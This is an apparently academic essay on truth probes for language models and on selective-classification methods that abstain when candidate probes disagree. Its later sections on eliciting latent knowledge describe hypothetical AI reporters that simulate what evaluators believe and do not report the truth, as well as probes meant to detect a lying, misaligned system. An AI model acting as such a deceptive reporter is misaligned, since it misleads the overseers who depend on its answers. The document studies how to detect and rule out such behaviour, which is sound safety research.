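The right answer depends on whether the researcher wants to know what the model believes or what is true. Suppose a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A probe that reads the model's belief perfectly answers yes to that claim, and a human-answer feature may also answer yes, since many people make the same mistake. The unanimity rule then answers yes, which is right about the model's belief but wrong about the capital. When the model is mistaken, agreement can at best certify what the model believes. A researcher who wants the facts needs a candidate that is right even where the model is wrong, which is hard to get from a function of that same model's activations.

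Most studies of truth probes test them against the facts, not against what the model believes. Poulis and colleagues, for example, label a statement true if it is factually correct. For "The city of Paris is in France", the facts and the model's belief almost certainly agree. But when a probe fails on a difficult sum, it may have misread the model's belief, or the model may have no correct belief to read. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that language models learn largely by imitating human text, so truth probes probably capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted human beliefs. High accuracy on familiar facts therefore doesn't rule out that a probe has found a feature representing what humans would answer.

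### Errors that no label exposes

The four hypotheses from the earlier table show what can happen when none of them is correct, even if every label is:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| h1 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| h2 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| h3 | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| h4 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

The learner abstains on Q2, sees the label yes, and removes h3 and h4. It then abstains on Q3, sees yes again, and removes h1. Only h2 remains, and it is wrong on Q1, Q4 and Q5. The best hypothesis was h4, which is wrong only on Q1 and Q2, but the learner removed it after seeing the label for Q2.

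The learner abstained twice, within its KWIK bound of three. That bound holds whether or not any hypothesis is correct, because every label for a disputed question removes at least one hypothesis. With eight candidate probes, none of them correct, the learner still abstains at most seven times, and may then answer every question with a probe that is often wrong.

When the answers are yes or no, the labels also can't show the learner that the true hypothesis is missing. The learner requests labels only for questions on which the surviving hypotheses disagree, so at least one of them always matches the label and the version space never becomes empty. Only a label for a question on which they all agree could show that they are all wrong. With more than two possible answers, a requested label can eliminate every survivor, for example if the survivors answer France and Spain and the label is Italy.

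Probes can share errors of this kind. The early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues separated true plain statements from false ones almost perfectly, but they ranked false negated statements above true ones. A learner with only these probes as candidates would probably give the wrong answer on most negated statements, because the probes would agree.

### Auditing unanimous answers

The remedy is for the researcher to also check a random sample of the agreed answers against the correct ones. If the learner is wrong on 1% of the questions it answers, a researcher who makes 300 independent checks will find no error only 4.9% of the time. So 300 checks without an error show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%.

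One error among 300 audits would raise that limit to about 1.6% and, if the label is right, would show that no candidate on the list is correct. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 audits without an error. Testing the premise takes far more labels than applying the rule, since seven labels for disputed questions are enough to narrow eight candidates to one.

The limit applies only to the distribution from which the audited questions came. An audit of geography questions doesn't measure the error rate in chemistry. Even within one distribution, the average error rate can be low while the learner always fails on one topic. If that topic makes up 0.5% of the answered questions, a random audit of 300 answers will include none from it 22% of the time. And if a later label removes a candidate, the learner starts to answer questions on which it used to abstain, so those answers need a separate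 audit.

### Whether one direction can be right everywhere

Researchers have tested whether a single linear direction separates true statements from false ones across many kinds of question. They usually report the AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random true statement a higher output than a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A high AUROC does not establish realizability, which requires a candidate hypothesis with a fixed cut-off that puts every statement on the correct side.

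*Social Priors* (2026) reports one of the best results. It took a single direction from Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged inside 15 models. On 200 held-out statements, its AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00, with a median of 0.96. That is good evidence for a stable direction. But at a cut-off that accepted 5% of false statements, the direction accepted only 76% of true ones in the median model. If half the statements are true, it misclassifies about 15% of the total.

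Logical consistency seems to improve as models become more capable. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions, in eight Llama models. The probes carried over on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The bar was low, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements also carried over to pairs joined by "and" or "or". When Bao and colleagues replaced that model's weights with random ones, AUROC on a simple topic fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes relied on something the model had learned.

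The same paper used a probe to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. Of the sampled answers, 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the sampled answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. It therefore accepted about 93% of the correct answers, but also about 65% of the wrong ones.

Probes can fail on questions harder than those they were trained on. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a given country, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." On lists of five cities its AUROC was 0.57, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations contained information that the first probe did not pick up. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The harder statements were also longer, which may explain part of these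 results. The experiments covered only four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

The wording of the prompt also matters. When Poulis and colleagues put the instruction "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the direction that best separated true from false became almost orthogonal to the one found without it. But the instruction also helped some probes transfer. A probe trained on one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple factual statements without the instruction and 1.0 with it.

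Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, are more pessimistic. They trained a separate probe on each of seven datasets, covering trivia, biology, mathematics and reading comprehension, to detect whether a model had answered a question correctly. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means orthogonal. Probes transferred between similar trivia datasets but mostly failed elsewhere. Training on six datasets didn't produce a good probe for the seventh, and neither did any weighted sum of the six separate directions. But a single probe trained on all seven was only slightly worse than the specialised ones.

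Azizian and colleagues also tried to make the probes more cautious on unfamiliar tasks by using labelled data to raise the confidence threshold for accepting an answer. They aimed to accept at most 30% of wrong answers. Ordinary probes accepted 34% of wrong answers and 52% of correct ones on average. The most cautious method accepted 9% of wrong answers, but only 24% of correct ones.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) object that poor transfer doesn't show that a general direction is absent, because training on one kind of question may fail to find it. They also argue that ordinary cosine similarity is misleading, because activations vary along relatively few directions. Suppose activations vary a lot along one axis and hardly at all along another. Probes with weights [1, 3] and [1, −3] then give nearly the same answers, although their cosine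 similarity is −0.8. In their experiments, a measure that accounts for this variation predicted transfer almost perfectly.

In Llama-3.3-70B, Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred well between five kinds of statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In the first, the model changed its answer to match that of a user who claimed expertise. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because those statements broke the user's expectation. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them.

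This is evidence that a general direction exists, but not that a correct hypothesis does. When Ying and colleagues extracted the general directions one by one, the first was right on about 85% of logical statements. Since a true statement counts as a lie under the dishonesty prompt, a probe that does well on every kind can't be tracking literal truth alone. It's also unclear whether the model uses such a direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing activations along most of the specialised directions slightly strengthened the model's preference for correct answers, while pushing them along the general one slightly weakened it.

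Perhaps the correct hypothesis isn't linear. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) added the word "True" or "False" to a model's answers and trained probes to detect whether the word was correct. They balanced the examples so that the probes couldn't rely on an answer's length or style. In three small models, non-linear probes had AUROCs of 0.76, 0.69 and 0.73 on new trivia questions, against 0.71, 0.61 and 0.63 for the best linear probes. On two other datasets, the non-linear probes did best in five of six cases, though their AUROC never exceeded 0.75. The theorems allow non-linear hypotheses, so a researcher could add a non-linear probe to the candidates, but it would still often be wrong.

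Realizability may nearly hold for a narrow use, such as probing a middle layer on plain statements about well-known facts. For broader uses, it's safer to expect every candidate to make some errors.

### Matching the best candidate

If every candidate makes mistakes, removing one after a single mistake can make the learner's answers less reliable. Suppose two probes are each wrong on 10% of questions, independently. They agree on 82% of questions and are both wrong on 1%, so a learner that answers only when they agree is wrong on about 1.2% of the questions it answers. When the learner sees its first label for a disputed question, it removes the probe that was wrong. It then answers every question, with an error rate of 10%.

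El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, accept that error-free answers appear unachievable without realizability. They aim instead for a learner that is as accurate as the best hypothesis in the class on the questions it answers. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, set the stronger goal that every answer match the best hypothesis's answer. They call a learner that meets this goal pointwise-competitive, and the method from the first paper produces one.

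The method keeps every hypothesis whose error rate on the labelled sample is close to the lowest, and answers only when all of these agree. To see how close is close enough, suppose that each hypothesis's error rate on the sample is within σ of its true error rate. Then:

1. The best hypothesis's sample error is at most its true error plus σ.
2. Its true error is at most that of the hypothesis that did best on the sample.
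3. That hypothesis's true error is at most its sample error plus σ.

Suppose every candidate's sample error is within σ of its true error. Then the best candidate's sample error is within 2σ of the lowest, so a learner that keeps every candidate in that range keeps the best one. For K fixed candidates and m randomly drawn labelled examples, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees the σ bound with probability at least 1 − δ when σ = √(ln(2K/δ)/(2m)). With three candidates, 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, 2σ is 9.8 percentage points. If the candidates are wrong on 5%, 12% and 30% of the sample, the learner keeps the first two and answers only where they agree. With 10,000 labels and the same error rates, 2σ falls to 3.1 points, so the learner keeps only the first.

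El-Yaniv and Wiener give an equivalent test for a single question. The learner finds the hypothesis with the lowest sample error, then the lowest error among hypotheses that give the opposite answer to this question. The difference between the two errors is the disbelief index, and the learner abstains if it is at most 2σ. If only the third candidate gives the opposite answer, the index is 25 points and the learner answers. If the second does, the index is 7 points and the learner abstains. El-Yaniv and Wiener tested an approximate version for linear classifiers on six medical datasets, with 100 training examples at a time. On five of the datasets, it beat a rule that abstains based on distance from the boundary. On one of those five, its error rate fell to zero as it abstained more, while the distance rule's error rate never fell below 8%.

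More labels don't always bring full coverage. If two candidates are each wrong on a different 10% of questions, they are equally accurate but disagree on 20%. A learner that matches the best candidate has no grounds for preferring either, so it must keep abstaining on that 20%. Wiener and El-Yaniv's coverage bound therefore assumes that hypotheses nearly as accurate as the best one mostly agree with it. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* removes this assumption with an improved method, but its bound on abstentions includes a term proportional to the best hypothesis's error rate, which doesn't shrink as labels accumulate.

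The guarantee also depends on where the labels come from, because the "best" candidate is the one with the lowest error rate on that distribution. If most of the labels are for easy questions, a human-answer feature may have the lowest error rate by a small margin. The learner then matches that feature on hard questions too, no matter how often it is wrong there.

### Approximate candidates and a grain of truth

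KWIK learning allows questions in any order, but Szita and Szepesvári point out that its standard definition covers only learners that can represent their environment without error. Their agnostic version allows some error, though learning can then be slower. For example, suppose a learner has a short list of K candidates that predict numbers, receives exact labels, and knows that one candidate is always within D of the correct answer. Whenever two surviving candidates differ by more than 2D, the learner abstains, sees the label, and removes every candidate that missed by more than D. At least one of the two must have missed by more than D, so the learner abstains at most K − 1 times. When no two survivors differ by more than 2D, it answers with the midpoint between the highest and lowest predictions. This midpoint is within D of every survivor, including the good candidate, so it is within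 2D of the correct answer.

If D is 0.1, the learner's answers are within 0.2 of the correct ones. The scheme is useless for yes/no answers, because a single mistake is an error of 1. The learner could instead tolerate a fixed number of mistakes, but Zhang and Chaudhuri showed that a learner allowed fewer mistakes than the best hypothesis makes may have to abstain forever.

Jessica Taylor proposed another relaxation in her MIRI talk. The system has a prior Q, the probability it gives to each possible rule before it sees any data. This prior is wrong in some way, and an unknown prior P is the right one. Taylor's "grain of truth" assumption is that, for every rule f,

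Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k

for some number k. Under this assumption, no event is more than k times as probable under P as under Q. Suppose a system gives eight candidates equal probability and one of them is in fact correct, so that k = 8. If the system abstains often enough to keep its own estimate of the chance of a serious error at 0.1%, the real chance is at most 0.8%. Taylor described early results suggesting that a system could perform well under this assumption and avoid catastrophic behaviour in at least some settings, such as learning from a stream of labelled examples.

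The assumption lets a system be badly wrong about which rules are likely, as long as it doesn't exclude the true one. If Q gives the true rule a probability of zero, no value of k satisfies the inequality. So if a system considers only eight probes, one of them must be right.

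## Whether correct labels arrive for the disputed questions

Even if one of the eight probes is right, the unanimity rule discards it for good after a single wrong label for a disputed question. Suppose labellers slip at random on 5% of questions, and narrowing eight candidates to one takes seven labels. The chance of losing the correct candidate along the way is

1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30%

The learner gets no warning when this happens.

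### Random slips

The simplest remedy is to collect several labels for each disputed question and use the majority answer. The majority of five independent labels is wrong on about 0.12% of questions, so the risk of losing the correct candidate over seven disputes falls to about 0.8%. This takes 35 labels in total. A longer list of candidates needs only a few more labels per dispute. With 1,024 candidates and a worst case of 1,023 disputes, five labels per dispute would still leave a 69% chance of losing the correct candidate, but eleven would reduce it to 0.6%.

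Counting errors across different questions is cheaper. For each pair of candidates, the learner keeps score on the questions where the two differ, and removes a candidate only when another is k points ahead of it. The unanimity rule is the case k = 1. A wrong candidate gains a point on the correct one with probability 0.05 and loses a point with probability 0.95, so the chance that it ever gets k points ahead is

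(0.05/0.95)^k = 1/19^k

With k = 3 and seven wrong candidates, the total risk is at most 0.1%. Each wrong candidate falls three points behind after an average of 3.3 labels, so the learner abstains at most about 23 times on average while the correct candidate survives. This takes fewer labels than majority voting and carries a lower risk. The method also works when a question misleads every labeller, as long as errors on different questions are independent.

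Research on agnostic active learning applies the same principle to infinite classes. *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) describes two algorithms that adapt the method of Cohn, Atlas and Ladner to noisy labels. Both keep a hypothesis until there is strong statistical evidence that another is better. The older algorithm, by Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, requests labels for random points in the disagreement region and calculates upper and lower bounds on each hypothesis's error rate there. It removes any hypothesis whose lower bound exceeds another's upper bound.

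Sampling inside the region of disagreement makes small differences in accuracy easier to detect. Suppose two hypotheses have overall error rates of 10% and 11% and differ on only 2% of questions. Within that 2%, one must be right 75% of the time and the other 25%, so a few dozen labels can be enough to tell which is more accurate.

The original method's error falls exponentially with the number of labels if they contain no noise. With noise, most classes have distributions on which no algorithm can do better than an excess error proportional to 1/√n after n labels, so halving the excess takes four times as many labels. Hanneke proved that the exponential rate returns if the best possible rule is in the class, no label is close to a coin toss and the disagreement coefficient is finite. Random errors in 5% of labels meet the condition on labels. For questions whose labels are close to a coin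 toss, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) lets the learner abstain for a slightly smaller penalty than guessing. Its algorithm abstains only on these questions and needs exponentially fewer labels than learning from random examples.

*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* covers learning a threshold on a line when each label is wrong with the same probability η, below one half, and an adversary inserts questions among the random ones. The learner knows the distribution of the random questions and sees a label after every question. It abstains throughout the stretch where the remaining thresholds disagree, divides that stretch into three parts of equal probability, and waits for a batch of labels from the middle part. It then discards every threshold whose error rate on the batch exceeds the lowest by a set margin.

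At least half of the batch lies on one side of the true cut. Any cut in the outer third on that side gets all those questions wrong, so the learner can discard that third. The thesis sets the margin at (1 − 2η)/2, but a cut that should be discarded may trail the true one by only that much on average. Halving the margin and doubling the batch repairs the proof. For a million questions and η = 5%, the repaired version needs batches of 546 labels. On average it gives at most one answer that differs from the true cut's, and abstains on at most about 41,000 random questions. Without noise, the learner abstained on fewer than 28.

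### Weighing the candidates

A learner can give each candidate a weight instead of removing candidates. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, do this for a learner that imitates a person, the demonstrator, and may ask her to act in its place. Each candidate is a model of the demonstrator that gives a probability to every action she might take. Whenever she acts, the learner multiplies each model's weight by the probability it gave her action, then rescales the weights to add up to one.

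The learner considers a model if the model's weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any model it considers assigns to that action, and asks with the remaining probability. For example, if two such models put the probability of yes at 0.9 and 0.6, the learner answers yes with probability 0.6, answers no with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3.

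To apply this to truth probes, we can treat each probe as a model of a labeller who gives the probe's answer 95% of the time. Each label then divides the weight of a candidate it contradicts by 19, relative to a candidate that matches it. With two candidates and α = 0.001, the learner ignores one once labels have contradicted it three more times than the other, as in the scoring method. But its weight never reaches zero, so later labels can restore it.

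Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays among those the learner takes seriously at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's starting weight. For eight equally weighted candidates and α = 0.001, that probability is at least 99.2%. Their limit on asking is much weaker. In the same example, it guarantees only that the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is at most about 400 billion. But the learner asked rarely in a simulation where it imitated a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, starting from about half a million possible models of her. Over 32,768 steps it asked 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

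Taking the lowest probability is safer than averaging over the models. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers an agent that maximises reward while staying close to an imitator. If the imitator averages over all its models, the agent can exploit far-fetched possibilities that the average has not ruled out, so the paper proposes the cautious imitator and lets the agent decline to act. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* notes that Bayesian methods in general have two demanding requirements. The weights must be possible to compute or approximate, and the hypotheses must include the true model or an approximation to it. With eight candidates the weights are easy to compute, so only the second requirement is a problem.

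Cohen and colleagues' learner also aims to imitate the demonstrator even when she is wrong. If all the models agree that she says yes to a true statement 95% of the time, the learner says no to it 5% of the time. A truth probe's user can avoid these errors by reporting the candidate's own answer. But if the labeller is always wrong about some topic, the weights will shift toward a candidate that is wrong about it too.

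### Labels that repeat human mistakes

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this problem with an AI system that guards a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a second component, the reporter, answers people's questions about what is happening. People train the reporter on cases they understand, and two kinds of reporter fit that training. The direct translator finds the answer in the system's model of the world and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

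The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares their answers to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?":

| What happened | What the camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | The diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief took it and hacked the camera | The diamond | yes | no |

For truth probes, a probe that reads the human-answer feature corresponds to the human simulator, and a probe that reads the model's belief corresponds to the direct translator. If the belief is right, the human answer is wrong on every question where the two probes disagree. A person who labels such a question gives that wrong answer, which rules out the belief probe and keeps the human-answer probe. If she is unsure and leaves the question unlabelled, both probes remain. No number of human labels can therefore rule out the human-answer probe.

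The remedies for random slips don't help with misconceptions that labelers share. Under the scoring rule with k = 3, the belief survives two of the resulting wrong labels and is eliminated by the third. Majority voting can increase the error rate. If 70% of people share a misconception, a single label is wrong 70% of the time, but a majority of five is wrong 84% of the time.

The argument assumes that the labeller knows no more than the person whose answers the feature tracks. Christiano and colleagues consider better-informed labellers. In one proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the viewers, and labels the result herself. She might exploit one of a hundred software flaws while a viewer checks three others and notices nothing. Her label rules out the candidate that tracks what a viewer would say, but not one that tracks what someone who had checked all hundred flaws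 would say. That second candidate fails when a theft depends on physics that no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but those people's labels would still fit a candidate that tracks what the best-informed people would say. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they count such a candidate as a failure even if it is unlikely to arise.

They are more hopeful about reducing wrong labels. People could mark an answer as wrong only when they are confident that another is better, and an AI critic could point out how they might be mistaken. Researchers could also recheck the few labels that most affect the outcome. Unlike a missing label, a wrong one can destroy the unanimity rule's guarantee against errors, so it is better to leave a doubtful question unlabelled than to guess.

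*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. In the paper's example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers see the same reports, which don't measure sunshine, so they can't directly check its answers about sunshine. Instead of learning to answer honestly, the system may learn to simulate how the developers evaluate answers. A learner that keeps both candidates, the honest one and the simulator, doesn't have to rely on training to produce the right one, but it has to abstain wherever they differ.

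### What happens when no label arrives

A missing label removes no candidates, so the correct one survives and the unanimity rule still can't give a wrong answer. But the version space stops shrinking. If two surviving candidates differ on 10% of questions and no label ever comes for those, the learner abstains on them forever. The KWIK bound of seven abstentions for eight candidates no longer applies, because it requires a label after every abstention.

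The effect of missing labels depends on which ones are missing. If each disputed question has an independent 1% chance of getting a correct label, the learner abstains at most 700 times on average before only the correct candidate remains. If a whole topic has no labels, the learner may have to abstain permanently on that topic, but only if the surviving candidates agree on every question that someone can label. If they disagree on such a question, a correct label for it rules out at least one wrong candidate for every topic.

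Researchers are therefore looking for a source of labels that can contradict human opinion at least once. They might also remove a candidate without any label, by testing how it behaves.

### Tests that need no labels

Burns sketched two such tests. One uses questions that are too hard for people. On these, a feature that represents what a human would say should be close to 0.5, indicating uncertainty, while the belief of a model that knows more than people should be near 0 or 1. A researcher would run both candidates on these questions and discard the one whose outputs are close to 0.5.

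This test could remove a candidate that tracks human knowledge, including its gaps. It works only if the model has confident beliefs about some questions that people can't answer, and if human ignorance shows up as 0.5. But mistaken people are often confident. The viewer of the hacked camera has no doubt that the diamond is safe, so the human simulator passes the test in the case that matters. Contrast-consistent search adds another difficulty, because its confidence penalty pushes probes away from 0.5 on their training questions.

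Burns's other test, presented as a rough sketch, is for a candidate that tracks what a misaligned AI system would say. If the only other candidate tracks what the model believes, every disagreement between the two is a lie by the imagined system. Burns conjectured that a model must keep track of these lies to simulate the liar, so a probe should predict the disagreements better from the liar's representations than from the honest ones. The test could rule out a candidate that tracks a deliberate deceiver, but not one that repeats honest human mistakes. It also assumes that the honest representations don't encode what a liar would say just as clearly, which isn't guaranteed.

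Another test, from the Alignment Research Center's prize contest, compares situations that look identical on camera but differ in the system's internal state. The human simulator must give the same answer in both, while the direct translator can tell them apart. The Center objected that a reporter could pass by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. This objection is strongest when training rewards the reporter for passing. With a fixed list of probes, the test could remove a pure human simulator, but a probe that responds to some irrelevant internal detail would still pass.

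Another proposal is to change a scenario gradually and check whether the answers change abruptly. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. The human simulator reports a theft on the first nine attempts and then reports that the diamond is safe, while the direct translator reports a theft every time. The test assumes that small changes in the world produce small changes in the system's internal state. The Alignment Research Center pointed out that a system might store its picture of the world as sentences, where adding the word "not" reverses the meaning.

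A model could also generate the missing labels itself. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes internal coherence maximization, which looks for a set of true/false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Such labels could remove a candidate whose answers don't fit together, but they might not remove the human-answer feature, because human opinions also fit together fairly well. The paper says it is unclear whether this method, or training on easy tasks to improve performance on hard ones, would work as well on tasks beyond human ability.

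### Outcomes that people observe later

Some questions that nobody can settle today will have an obvious answer next year. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers had calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope, about one degree from the predicted position. An observation like this can rule out a candidate that tracks what people believed beforehand, if the researcher recorded the candidates' answers before the outcome was known.

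A model's belief about the future won't always be right, so outcomes act like noisy labels. Suppose the belief is right on 80% of the forecasts where two candidates differ. The scoring method with k = 4 then has a 0.4% risk of removing the belief, and takes about seven disputed outcomes on average to remove the other candidate. These figures assume the outcomes are independent, which would not hold for twenty forecasts about the same election.

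Waiting for labels can also increase the number of abstentions. If every label arrives D questions late, the learner may abstain on all the questions in between, so the bound for eight candidates with exact labels rises from 7 abstentions to 7·(D + 1). With a delay of a thousand questions, the bound is 7,007.

Later observation can't rule out a candidate that predicts what people will eventually conclude. If a thief's fake screen rips a week later, people learn of the theft, and the candidate gives the right answer. If the screen never rips, people go on believing that the diamond is safe, and the candidate matches their wrong label. Friedl and colleagues expect that people will never directly observe some facts of interest.

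### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics offers labels that don't depend on human judgement, because a program called a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof. A proof of a statement labels it true, and a proof of its negation labels it false. In 2026 AI systems have produced machine-checked proofs that label statements people had not been able to settle. These labels contain almost no random errors, so one contradiction is enough to remove a candidate.

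A proof of a statement mathematicians already believed removes few candidates, because the human-answer feature would also have labelled it true. Disproofs of popular conjectures are more useful, as are proofs about obscure statements on which people have no opinion. If a candidate does no better than a coin toss on the obscure statements, its chance of surviving ten labels is about one in a thousand. The candidate that reads the model's belief survives only if the model was right every time. Otherwise the researcher has to go back to scoring, or use only questions that the model can reliably solve.

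The label also has to be for the same question the candidates answered. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person or another program has to make sure that the statement means the same as the question in ordinary language. The candidates have to answer before the proof becomes public, because a feature that tracks what a well-informed person would say changes afterwards.

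The larger assumption is that a candidate that is right about mathematics is also right about other things. This is true if some candidate on the list is correct everywhere and proofs have removed all the others. But a candidate might match proof in mathematics and human opinion in medicine. It would agree with every machine-checked label, so only a correct label for a disputed medical question could remove it.
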